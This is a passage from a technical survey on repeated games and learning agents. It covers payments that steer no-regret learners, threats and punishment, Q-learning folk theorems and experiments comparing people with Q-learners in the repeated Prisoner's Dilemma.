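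Without a common prior, the company forecasts quality from past drugs and uses that forecast in place of the prior. The company also allows for a regulator that makes small mistakes. The trial above is fragile because the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting a recommended drug. If the company instead recommended 40% of bad drugs, a recommended drug would be good with probability 0.56, and the approval rate would fall only from 67% to 60%.

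The company's trials depend on the quality of past drugs but not on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator therefore can't influence future trials, so its discount factor is irrelevant, but the company also can't punish or reward the regulator for its decisions.

Ordinary regret is too weak a standard for an agent that may know more than the designer. For example, a regulator with inside knowledge can easily do better than any fixed rule, so it could respond erratically to some trials and still have no regret. Camara and colleagues therefore require the agent to have low counterfactual internal regret, which means it must use its information consistently, including any information its behaviour would have revealed under other mechanisms.

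If this regret vanishes and the regulator knows no more than the company, the company eventually does as well on average as it would have with the best fixed trial, subject to some restrictions on the game. If the regulator may know more, the guarantee is weaker by an amount that depends on how much the hidden information could matter.

### Steering learners with payments

A designer can also influence learners directly by paying them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that knows the game and wants no-regret learners to play a particular equilibrium.

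Suppose two hunters choose between a stag and a hare. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 0.5, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium, and learners can get stuck there. The mediator can offer each hunter a small bonus α for hunting the stag, and a further 1 for doing so if the other hunts a hare. Hunting the stag then earns 1 + α whatever the other does. Once both hunt the stag, the mediator pays each only α.

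For any pure-strategy equilibrium of a one-round game with payoffs between 0 and 1, similar payments make the target action better than any other by at least α. Each deviation therefore adds at least α to a learner's regret. If a learner's total regret after T rounds is at most √T, a typical bound, it deviates in at most √T/α rounds. A larger α reduces deviations but requires larger payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues choose α proportional to T^(−1/4), so that the average payment and the share of rounds with deviations both shrink at that rate.

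| Rounds | Bonus α | Largest share of rounds in which a learner deviates | Largest average payment to a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 |

These figures ignore constants that depend on the game. Total spending also keeps rising, here from up to 2,000 to up to 2 million per learner. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in every game. In their counterexample, the learners leave the bad equilibrium only when the mediator's offers make it unstable, and the mediator then pays them more than 0.5 per round. A budget of B can therefore keep them out of it for fewer than 2B rounds.

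In games with several moves, the mediator may see only what happened, not what agents would have done in situations that didn't arise. It can still steer the agents, but average payments and deviations shrink only at the rate T^(−1/8), and the largest payment it may have to make grows with T.

All these results require the target to be an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the running example, the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round of mutual cooperation, forever. That minimum equals each agent's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives another game in which private signals and vanishing payments are not enough, and the mediator has to keep paying a constant average amount.

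### Learning the agents' payoffs by paying them

A mediator that doesn't know the game can first use payments to learn it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single learner. The learner's choices depend on earlier payments as well as current ones, so the mediator can't reliably infer its preferences by raising the payment for an action until the learner switches to it. A learner that has done very well so far may ignore a change in payments for a long time without having any regret.

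Their method instead lowers the payment for the action the learner chooses and raises the payments for the others. If the learner prefers action A to action B by 0.4, the average payments settle at about 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. This difference reveals the learner's preference, whatever no-regret algorithm it uses.

With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. It signals to the agents which situation they are in, and the method assumes that each agent has low regret separately for each signal. Learning payoffs to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The number of rounds also grows with the number of action combinations, which is already 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. No payment needs to exceed twice the range of an agent's payoffs.

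After learning the game, the mediator can steer the agents towards its own goal. Its average result after payments comes within an amount proportional to T^(−1/4) of the best it could have sustained if it had known the payoffs from the start. The best plan may include permanent payments if they are worth the cost.

That plan isn't always mutual cooperation. Suppose the mediator wants to maximize the agents' total payoff minus what it pays them. In the running example, mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 but costs 4, leaving 2, the same as unpaid mutual defection. The mediator would do better to tell one agent to cooperate and the other to defect, swapping their roles from round to round. The total is then 5, and the mediator pays the cooperator only slightly more than 1, leaving almost 4.

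There is also a limit to what the mediator can learn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's choices reveal only the differences between the payoffs of its own actions. They don't reveal how much it benefits from what the others do. The following table gives Row's payoffs in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 in both versions | 0 or 3 |
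| **Row defects** | 5 in both versions | 1 or 4 |

In both versions, Row gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so a no-regret learner would respond to payments the same way. But mutual cooperation is better for Row than mutual defection in the first version and worse in the second. A mediator that has learned everything it can from Row's choices still doesn't know which outcomes are efficient for the agents. To find out, it would have to let Row's choices affect Column's action, as reports do in the processor example.

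*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces what the mediator has to observe. The mediator learns and steers at the same time in games with several moves, and it sees only one realized outcome per round. Over T rounds, the distance from the target play and from the mediator's best equilibrium value shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink roughly as T^(−1/8). Over 100 million rounds, the mediator would use about a million for learning. With two agents, it would also have to be able to pay up to 160 times the range of their payoffs in a single round. It owes this much only when one agent follows its recommendations and another doesn't, which becomes rare, but the agents have to believe that it would pay.

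In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner estimates agents' preferences from their responses to its payments, and adds small random changes to the payments so that the responses remain informative. The planner's average regret and average net budget imbalance both go to zero. But the agents respond to each set of payments by playing an equilibrium, so the planner doesn't have to deal with agents that are still learning.

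### When a patient agent learns the mechanism

Agents can also learn what the designer knows. Doval and Smolin study a designer that repeatedly uses the same mechanism with an agent that observes its own results. In their example, a good is worth either 0.5 or 1 to a buyer, and the value is redrawn each round. Demand stays either high or low throughout, and only the seller knows which. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 2/3 if demand is high and 1/3 if it is low.

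If the seller and buyer meet once, the seller can give the good away when demand is low and charge 1.5 when it is high. The buyer must agree before knowing the price. A buyer with a value of 0.5 thinks there is a 1/3 chance that demand is high, so it expects to pay 0.5. A buyer with a value of 1 expects to pay 1. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller earns 0.75 on average, the good's full average value to the buyer.

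With repetition, the buyer learns the price after one round. If the good is free, the buyer keeps taking it, and if it costs 1.5, the buyer never comes back. The seller's average revenue therefore falls towards zero.

Doval and Smolin show that when the designer's information doesn't directly affect the agent's payoffs, as here, the designer can do no better than reveal it. The seller should charge 0.5 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns about 0.58 on average. Doval and Smolin also prove that their model describes exactly what a designer can achieve when an infinitely patient agent faces the same mechanism forever.

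A designer that can change the mechanism in response to past reports can also punish an agent whose reports don't occur with the right frequencies, much as a quota does. But it can't hide its information any better, and when payments are possible, this flexibility doesn't change which goods it can allocate to whom. Patience makes threats more effective in the folk theorems, but here it limits a designer that relies on keeping agents uninformed.

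### Payments compared with threats

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Discount factor | What the designer has to know | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of permanent defection | At least 1/2 in the running example | The temptation, the harm from punishment and δ | None |
| Quotas on reports | High relative to the length of a block | How often each preference occurs | None |
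| Balanced transfers | Any, if someone enforces the payments | The probabilities of preferences, and δ if preferences persist | None |
| Fines for exposed lies | None needed for regret matching | The possible preferences and suitable alternatives | None once agents are honest |
| Steering to an equilibrium | None needed for no-regret learners | The game and a limit on the agents' regret | Average vanishes, but total grows |
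| Steering in an unknown game | None needed for no-regret learners | The available actions and its own goal | May include permanent payments |

A designer needs less information to use payments than to use threats, because payments only have to outweigh the immediate gain from deviating. In the running example, the designer can learn that this gain is 2 by watching how an agent responds to payments. To know whether a threat will work, the designer also needs to know the agent's discount factor and how much the punishment would harm the agent. The two versions of Row's payoffs show that responses to payments don't reveal that harm.

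A designer can also combine the two. If it pays each agent s after every round of mutual cooperation, grim trigger sustains cooperation when

δ ≥ (2 − s)/4.

A payment of 1 lowers the required discount factor from 1/2 to 1/4, and a payment of 2 lowers it to 0. But patience can replace part of the payment only for agents that take future punishment into account. A no-regret learner that compares its actions one round at a time, taking the others' play as given, needs the full payment of 2, however long the game is likely to last.

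## Can learning rules find and keep an equilibrium that rests on punishment?

A threat of punishment works only if the punishing agent remembers defections and the other agent connects its own defection with its later losses. Many learning programs lack one of these abilities. Programs with both may still not reach a cooperative equilibrium, because the folk theorems prove that one exists but don't give agents a way to find it.

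### A policy without memory cannot punish

Some learning programs estimate a single value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. Once such a program has finished learning, it does the same thing whatever its partner has just done, so its partner loses nothing later by defecting now. To punish defection, a program needs a policy that takes some record of past play as input.

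How many past rounds a program can see limits the punishments it can use. Suppose two programs see only the previous round. They can play grim trigger by cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else, because each round of mutual defection then leads to another. But they can't defect for exactly two rounds and then cooperate again, because the first round of mutual defection looks the same as the second. They must either resume cooperation after one round, which is too short to deter anyone in the running example, or never resume it. Farrell and Maskin's penance fails too, because a round in which the offender cooperates and the punisher defects looks like a new offence by the punisher. Programs that see the previous two rounds can use the two-round punishment.

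*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of finite recall from finite memory. A program with finite recall can use only the last few rounds, while one with finite memory has a limited number of internal states but can use one to store a defection from a thousand rounds ago.

While a program is still learning, its estimates also depend on past play. If Row keeps defecting against a program without a record, that program's estimate for cooperation falls, and it may start defecting too. This resembles punishment, but the program is only responding to low payoffs, whatever caused them.

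### Why low regret leads to defection

A program that remembers past rounds may still ignore punishment when it evaluates its own choices. The usual measure of regret, external regret, compares what a program earned with what the best fixed action would have earned against the same actions by its partner. After T rounds, total regret is

max over a of Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ is the program's action in round t, bₜ is its partner's action, and u is the program's payoff. The formula holds bₜ fixed, although the partner might have acted differently if the program had.

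Suppose Row cooperates with a grim-trigger partner for 100 rounds and earns 300. Defecting every round would have earned 500 if the partner had still cooperated each time, so Row's regret is 200. But if Row had defected from the start, it would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total.

In the running example, each round in which Row cooperates adds 2 to its regret for not defecting if Column cooperates, and 1 if Column defects. A learner whose total regret over T rounds is at most √T can therefore cooperate in at most √T rounds, such as 100 out of 10,000. This limit holds against any partner and doesn't depend on the discount factor. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, likewise note that mutual defection is the only outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither agent has positive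 regret.

The result changes if the learner chooses between whole strategies instead of single actions. With δ = 0.9, the average discounted payoffs are:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Row always defects** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Both agents playing grim trigger is now an equilibrium of the table, so a learner can cooperate without regret. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the learners may end up at either. This approach is also slow, because the agents must play the whole repeated game many times, and each game lasts ten rounds on average.

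### Agents that try to predict each other

An agent could also try to work out its partner's strategy instead of measuring regret. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 model, each agent assigns probabilities to its partner's possible strategies, updates them as it observes play, and always chooses a best reply. These strategies cover the whole repeated game, so the agent takes future punishment into account. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each agent initially gives positive probability to the other's true strategy.

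Even then, the equilibrium may be bad. Suppose two agents with δ = 0.6 each think that the other plays grim trigger with probability 0.4 and otherwise always defects. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the probability of grim trigger is at least 0.5, so both defect in every round. Each agent gave its partner's true strategy, always defecting, a probability of 0.6 and now predicts its partner perfectly. But neither learns that a more optimistic partner would have cooperated.

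John Nachbar showed in 1997 that Kalai and Lehrer's condition is hard for both agents to meet. Suppose each agent expects its partner to use some strategy that depends only on the last ten rounds, but doesn't know which one. Its best reply may depend on evidence from much earlier rounds, and would then be a strategy its partner never considered. Nachbar proved that, for broad classes of beliefs, agents can't learn to predict each other while also playing best replies. This limits where Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies but doesn't contradict it. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) also cites Foster and Young (2001) for games in which this kind of learning does not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

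Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a different obstacle in 2003. They studied uncoupled rules, in which an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on how the others play, but not on the others' payoffs. They proved that if agents adjust smoothly and without randomness to current play, no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Almost all learning programs are uncoupled, since they have no access to their partners' payoffs.

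Under this theorem, a rule may still succeed in a particular game even if it fails in others, and the theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or a longer memory. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reports only one rule that needs nothing but an agent's own payoffs and is guaranteed to reach efficient pure equilibria, a version of trial-and-error learning by Pradelski and Young. In general, the worst-case time that such rules need grows exponentially with the parameters of the game. Applied directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium-seeking rule could find only mutual defection. To find cooperation, the agents would have to treat whole strategies, such as grim trigger, as their actions.

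### Partners that adapt

A better standard than external regret would account for the partner's reactions. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses adaptive regret, which compares an agent's long-run average payoff with what it would have averaged by following another strategy from the start. Against grim trigger in the running example, permanent cooperation averages 3 and permanent defection averages 1, so an agent that cooperates has no adaptive regret for not defecting.

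But no learner can guarantee low adaptive regret against every partner. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples, Row chooses between actions A and B, and Column can also choose a safe action. Row gets 2 if both choose A or both choose B, 1 if Column plays safe, and 0 otherwise. One possible Column plays A until Row chooses B, then plays safe forever. Another plays B until Row chooses A, then plays safe forever. Whichever action Row chooses first, it lowers its payoff by 1 in every later round against one of these partners, and Row can't know which one it faces. The best Row can do is choose its first action at random, which averages 1.5 against each.

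This partner never forgives, so Loftin and Oliehoek next consider partners that always do. They call a partner open-ended if the long-run average payoff from each fixed action is the same whatever has happened before. Row can then recover from any mistake by choosing the right action and keeping to it. Surprisingly, learning can still fail. For any number of actions N ≥ 3, there is a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, whatever rule Row uses, some open-ended partner leaves Row with adaptive regret of at least

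½ × ((N − 2)/N − κ)²,

where κ can be any small positive number. With ten actions, this is about 0.32. It approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

Suppose two programs, Row and Column, each choose one of ten radio channels every round, and each gets 1 if they choose the same one. If Row's learning rule eventually settles on a channel, Column chooses at random until Row has almost certainly settled. From then on, Column joins Row only on the channel that Row was least likely to settle on. Row then averages at most about 0.2, although it could have averaged 1 by using that channel.

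If Row's rule never stops switching, Column predicts how long Row will stay on its current channel, chooses channels at random for that long, and then joins Row if Row is still there. Row could average 1 by staying on any channel forever, but it almost always leaves too early. If Row's rule changes to allow longer trials, Column waits longer. These payoffs are long-run averages without discounting, so the problem remains even if the players are infinitely patient.

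The theorem assumes that Row knows its payoffs but not Column's strategy. Column's strategy is built to defeat Row's exact rule. If Row's rule may settle or keep switching, Column's strategy may require calculations that no program can complete. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning program can succeed against every open-ended partner that is itself a program. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that learners usually fail to cooperate.

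Existing guarantees rely on the stronger assumption that Row can judge an action from a trial of limited length, whatever happened earlier. This assumption fails with some ordinary learners. For example, a partner that uses fictitious play chooses the best reply to how often Row has played each action in the past. If there are only two channels and Row has spent 1,000 rounds on one, Row must spend more than 1,000 rounds on the other before this partner follows. A 500-round trial would make the second channel look worthless.

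Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For instance, a partner might choose the simplest of its best replies. This assumption would exclude many of the strange partners in the proof, but it could also exclude punishment. If Column is certain that Row will cooperate, it earns 3 a round from either grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, and unconditional cooperation is simpler. Once Column has dropped the threat, Row can earn 5 by defecting. A slight preference for simplicity therefore undermines a good equilibrium here, although it helped the designer remove bad ones in Lee and Sabourian's regimes.

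### Learning from a population that already cooperates

A learner that can't cooperate with every partner may still be able to cooperate with partners of a familiar kind. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok consider an AI agent that has seen records of how members of a population interact, and then meets a new member whose payoffs it doesn't know. They call a population socially intelligent if every member has low external regret against any partner, and any two members do about as well as in some stage-game equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

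Neither condition is enough alone. When no-regret learners play each other, their average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria, a broad class that can include very inefficient outcomes. Loftin and colleagues cite a proof that, for every such equilibrium of a two-agent game, some pair of no-regret learners converges to it. An agent doesn't learn how to reach good outcomes from records of members that always reach bad ones.

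Members that cooperate with each other but may have high regret cause a different problem, because they can punish any unfamiliar behaviour forever. They might begin with a secret handshake, a series of moves that reveals each agent's payoffs. Two agents with two actions each have about a thousand possible five-round openings and about a million ten-round ones, so an outsider that has not seen the right opening will probably fail the handshake.

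*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a similar risk for an AI assistant. A manager spends weeks teaching it to write considerately, but it keeps sending curt messages under pressure, and she stops using it. Meanwhile, her colleagues have stopped telling it about their personal constraints. An assistant that has learned only from conversations between people may have seen no examples of how to recover when people stop relying on it or confiding in it.

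When both conditions hold, the agent can use a strategy Loftin and colleagues call imitate-then-commit. It first copies a typical member for a limited number of rounds, until the pair's average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. Then it commits to a fixed, possibly random, way of choosing actions that makes the partner's best reply at least as good for the partner as the pair's play so far. A partner with low regret will find a reply that is almost as good.

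The agent therefore needs only enough records to imitate the opening. With two actions, two possible types of partner and a five-round opening, the paper's bound requires about 36 million recorded interactions to keep the imitation error below 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, but it grows exponentially with the length of the opening, so imitating a 100-round interaction would be infeasible.

This result can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stage game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, so a population that always defects counts as socially intelligent. Loftin and colleagues also measure success by the partner's payoff, expecting the AI agent will usually do well when its partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with a defector would pass this test while earning nothing. The method suits tasks where the difficulty is agreeing on a convention,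 and it doesn't use punishment.

### Punishing deviations from the learning rule

A designer who can choose the learning rule for every agent doesn't need to guess how partners behave, but must ensure that no agent gains by switching to another rule. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms* points out that agents who all follow a rule can reach an equilibrium even when following the rule is not itself an equilibrium. Unconditional cooperation is an extreme case, because either agent would gain by defecting.

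*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) shows that a single strategic agent can exploit others that follow an uncoupled learning rule. It also considers an agent that deviates by feeding distorted payoffs into the same rule everyone else uses. Agents that see only their own payoffs would find this deviation hard to detect.

*Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extends the logic of the folk theorem to learning rules. In an efficient learning equilibrium, each agent's learning rule is a best reply to the others'. The agents must also reach the desired payoff, and deviations must stop being worthwhile, within a number of rounds that doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game.

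For example, suppose two programs begin without knowing the payoffs of the running example and can observe each other's actions and payoffs. Under their rule, they try all four combinations of actions once and then cooperate, but defect forever after any deviation. Row gets 3, 0, 5 and 1 in the four trial rounds, and 3 in every later round. If Row secretly knows the payoffs already, it can defect in the first round and get 5, but it then gets 1 in every later round. Following the rule is better when δ is at least about 0.65. This threshold is higher than grim trigger's 0.5 because the agents have to get through the trial rounds before they can settle into cooperation.

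This example makes punishment easy by specifying it in advance. In an unfamiliar game, a punisher may first have to learn which of its actions hurt the deviator, and this delays the punishment.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium exists under perfect monitoring, with a stage-game equilibrium payoff as the target. The journal version, *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004), adds a variant that maximizes the agents' total payoff. With imperfect monitoring, such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, but it does when all agents share the same interests. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) applies the idea to auctions, where deviations become unprofitable soon enough that the result also covers impatient bidders. It also allows the monitoring device to fail at first, as long as it eventually becomes reliable.

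A designer needs considerable control to use these results, because all agents must start with compatible rules. If two companies train their agents separately, each agent may punish the other for following a different but equally cooperative rule.

### A folk theorem for Q-learning

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues ask whether standard learning rules can keep agents at a punishment-based equilibrium. One of these rules is Q-learning, in which a program stores an estimated value for each action after each possible record of recent play. After taking an action, it updates the estimate as follows:

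new estimate = old estimate + step × (payoff + δ × highest estimate for the next record − old estimate).

The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores. Punishment after a defection reduces the term with δ, which lowers the estimate for that defection.

Suppose both programs see only the previous round and have δ = 0.9. On the scale of a single round, the correct estimates when both play grim trigger are:

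| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 1.4 |
| Anything else | 0.9 | 1 |

The programs cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after anything else. Slight errors in their estimates don't change this, because the better action is strictly better in both cases. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting would have equal values after mutual cooperation, and any small error could end cooperation.

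Askenazi-Golan and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem. For any feasible payoffs above the minmax and any desired accuracy, patient Q-learners can stay, with probability as close to 1 as desired, at strategies that yield approximately those payoffs. The theorem requires that:

- δ is close enough to 1, and the programs can recall enough rounds to carry out the punishments;
- every program observes all past actions;
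- the equilibrium is subgame-perfect and strict, so that any deviation causes a loss;
- the estimates start close enough to their equilibrium values, and the learning steps are small and shrink over time.

Here the minmax allows only punishments that don't randomize, because Q-learners generally can't learn to randomize as the folk theorem's punishers do. This restriction doesn't change the minmax payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a game where one agent gets 1 for matching the other's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise, the restriction raises that agent's minmax payoff from 1/2 to 1.

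The requirement on the starting estimates makes the convergence local. The theorem shows that learners near a cooperative equilibrium will probably stay there, but not that learners with arbitrary starting estimates will find it. The theorem also applies to bad equilibria, such as the one where both programs always defect. The correct estimates there are 0.9 for cooperating and 1 for defecting after every record, so defecting is strictly better and learners that start nearby tend to stay there.

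Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that standard learning algorithms are "prone to discover" such equilibria. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because they leave open how quickly learners converge and how large the region around each equilibrium is from which they do so. If that region is much larger for permanent defection than for cooperation, most untrained programs may end up defecting.

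Patience also makes the threat of punishment harder for a learning program to keep. With δ = 0.99, the discounted sum of payoffs after a defection is 100 for a program that defects and 99 for one that cooperates in the next round, so the program must distinguish two values that differ by only 1%. With δ = 0.9, they differ by 10%.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues acknowledge that correct estimates don't guarantee high payoffs during training either. Exploratory defections can set off punishments even when both programs have learned the right policy.

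They prove a similar result for a family of rules that directly adjust a program's strategy toward higher payoffs, including ordinary gradient learning. The programs play the repeated game many times, and δ is the probability that each game continues for another round. Here too, convergence is guaranteed only when the programs start near the equilibrium. They learn only from what happens in play, so once defections stop, they no longer learn how to respond to one. The theorem therefore guarantees that the programs cooperate in situations that arise, but not that they keep exactly their original responses to situations that don't.

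With noisy public signals, both results still hold if the equilibrium is strict and requires only finite recall. With private signals, agents in many equilibria must keep revising their beliefs about what the others have seen, which takes more memory than these programs have.

### Is it feasible to compute the equilibrium?

A learning rule that always reached an equilibrium quickly would also be a fast way to compute one, so if computing an equilibrium is hard, no practical learning rule can reach one quickly in every game.

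Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single-round game is probably hard in general, even with two agents. It is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method. With two agents, repeating the game makes an equilibrium easier to find. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reports that Littman and Stone showed in 2005 how to find an equilibrium of a two-agent repeated game using the ideas behind the folk theorem. The agents don't have to find an equilibrium of the single-round game if they can agree on a pattern of play and punish departures from it.

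Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more agents is as hard as finding one for a single-round game, as long as δ is not too close to 1. They turn any single-round game into a repeated game with one more agent. Anyone who found an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game could use it to calculate one for the original game.

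Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but dispute its implications for real programs. Borgs and colleagues allow deviations that no program could compute in a reasonable time, and their agents can't remember calculations from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues limit all agents to feasible calculations but let them remember earlier ones. Under these assumptions, an approximate equilibrium can be found quickly if secure public-key encryption exists.

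Encryption helps because punishers may need to coordinate without their target knowing. Suppose an intruder chooses one of two doors and gets 0 if both guards are at that door and 1 otherwise. If the guards choose independently, they can catch it at most a quarter of the time, so it averages at least 0.75. If they secretly share a coin flip and go to the same door, they catch it half the time and it averages 0.5. A public coin flip wouldn't help, because the intruder would see it too and choose the other door.

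Halpern and colleagues' agents create this secret through their moves in the game:

1. They repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If one agent deviates, the others use encrypted messages, spelled out in their actions, to share a secret random number.
3. They use this number to generate actions that look random to the deviator, and punish it forever.

The threat in the third step might not be credible, because punishing can lower the punishers' own payoffs. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version with shorter punishments, which is approximately subgame-perfect against feasible deviations. In this version, the agents also change their encryption keys regularly, so a deviator that happens to have the right key can't gain much from it.

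These methods compute an equilibrium of a known game, and all agents must then play that same equilibrium. They don't show that ordinary trial-and-error learners would develop encryption by themselves.

### Haggling over hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian haggling is a proposal for how agents can reach efficient outcomes without predicting each other exactly or agreeing on an equilibrium in advance. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of how the world behaves. Such an agent doesn't need to predict its partner fully, so it can avoid the problem Nachbar identified.

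Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about what its partner might do. It judges each hypothesis by the payoff that hypothesis would guarantee if true, and acts on the most promising one until its partner's behavior contradicts it. Then it moves to the best remaining hypothesis. In the running example, each agent might start by expecting to exploit the other. They both defect, discover they were wrong, and gradually lower their demands until they are compatible.

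Some hypotheses work like passwords. For instance, an agent might suppose that if it plays a certain sequence of moves, its partner will cooperate for as long as it does. If both agents finish suitable passwords at the same time, they start cooperating and neither sees its hypothesis contradicted. The hypothesis guarantees nothing after a defection, so the agent assumes the worst about what would follow one. This gives it a reason to keep cooperating, even if it doesn't know how its partner would respond.

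The proposal proves a result about one agent's payoff. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, then as δ approaches 1, its payoff approaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The claim that two agents typically reach an efficient outcome is a conjecture supported by an informal argument. The argument assumes that the agents have many password hypotheses of different lengths and that they are patient, because they may have to test many of these hypotheses.

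The proposal also assumes that all agents follow this procedure, although they may start with different hypotheses. They must know their own payoffs, see one another's actions and use hypotheses without probabilities. An agent must always be able to return to the starting point of a hypothesis after testing another one. This excludes partners that play grim trigger, since they never cooperate again after a single defection.

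Even under these assumptions, an agent that lowers its demands much faster than its partner may settle for mutual defection. With three agents, two can agree too early. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 can receive 3, 3 and 1 respectively, but each begins by demanding 3. If they all lower their demands to 2 at the same time, agents 1 and 2 may find that they can secure 2 each without agent 3, which then gets nothing. Agents 1 and 2 then stop lowering their demands, although all three would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1.

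## What do learning agents do when the future is made to count more?

Q-learners that start near a cooperative equilibrium tend to stay there, but an engineer can't infer from this what untrained programs will do, or whether making them more patient will help. Experimenters can find out by having agents play the same game at several discount factors (δ). Cooperation usually rises with δ in these experiments. However, agents can cooperate without any threat of punishment, so what happens after a defection also matters.

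### People and Q-learners in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Q-learning programs in 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player earns 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The versions differ in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95).

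In the experiments with people, δ is the chance of another round. Participants play for money, keep the same partner until the game ends, and then start a new game with someone else. Kasberger and colleagues ran new sessions with 240 people for four of the twelve versions and took the data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

For the programs, δ is the weight on future payoffs in the Q-learning formula. Two programs that see only the previous round play one continuous game. They explore often at first, then less and less. Training ends when neither program has changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then stop the learning and measure cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They repeat the process with 1,000 pairs for each version.

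The grim-trigger formula implies that cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.72 with the lowest reward, 0.40 with the middle one and 0.08 with the highest. Eleven of the 12 versions meet this condition, but that is not enough for a player that is unsure what its partner will do. The third column of the table shows how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger for grim trigger to beat permanent defection, assuming the partner otherwise always defects. The last two columns cover programs that explore little and programs that explore a lot, which try each action in each situation an average of 20 and 1,000 times, respectively, through exploration alone.

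| Reward | δ | Probability needed | People | Q-learners, little exploration | Q-learners, much exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | none is enough | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
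| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

People cooperate more as δ rises, although cooperation levels off near 90% with the highest reward. They cooperate in at least 36% of rounds in the nine versions where an even chance that their partner plays grim trigger is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and in at most 21% in the other three. According to Kasberger and colleagues, a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same tendency across many experiments with people.

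The size of the reward seems to affect cooperation separately from the needed probability. That probability is lower with a reward of 32 and δ = 0.9 than with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, yet people cooperate in only 36% of rounds in the first case, compared with 60% in the second.

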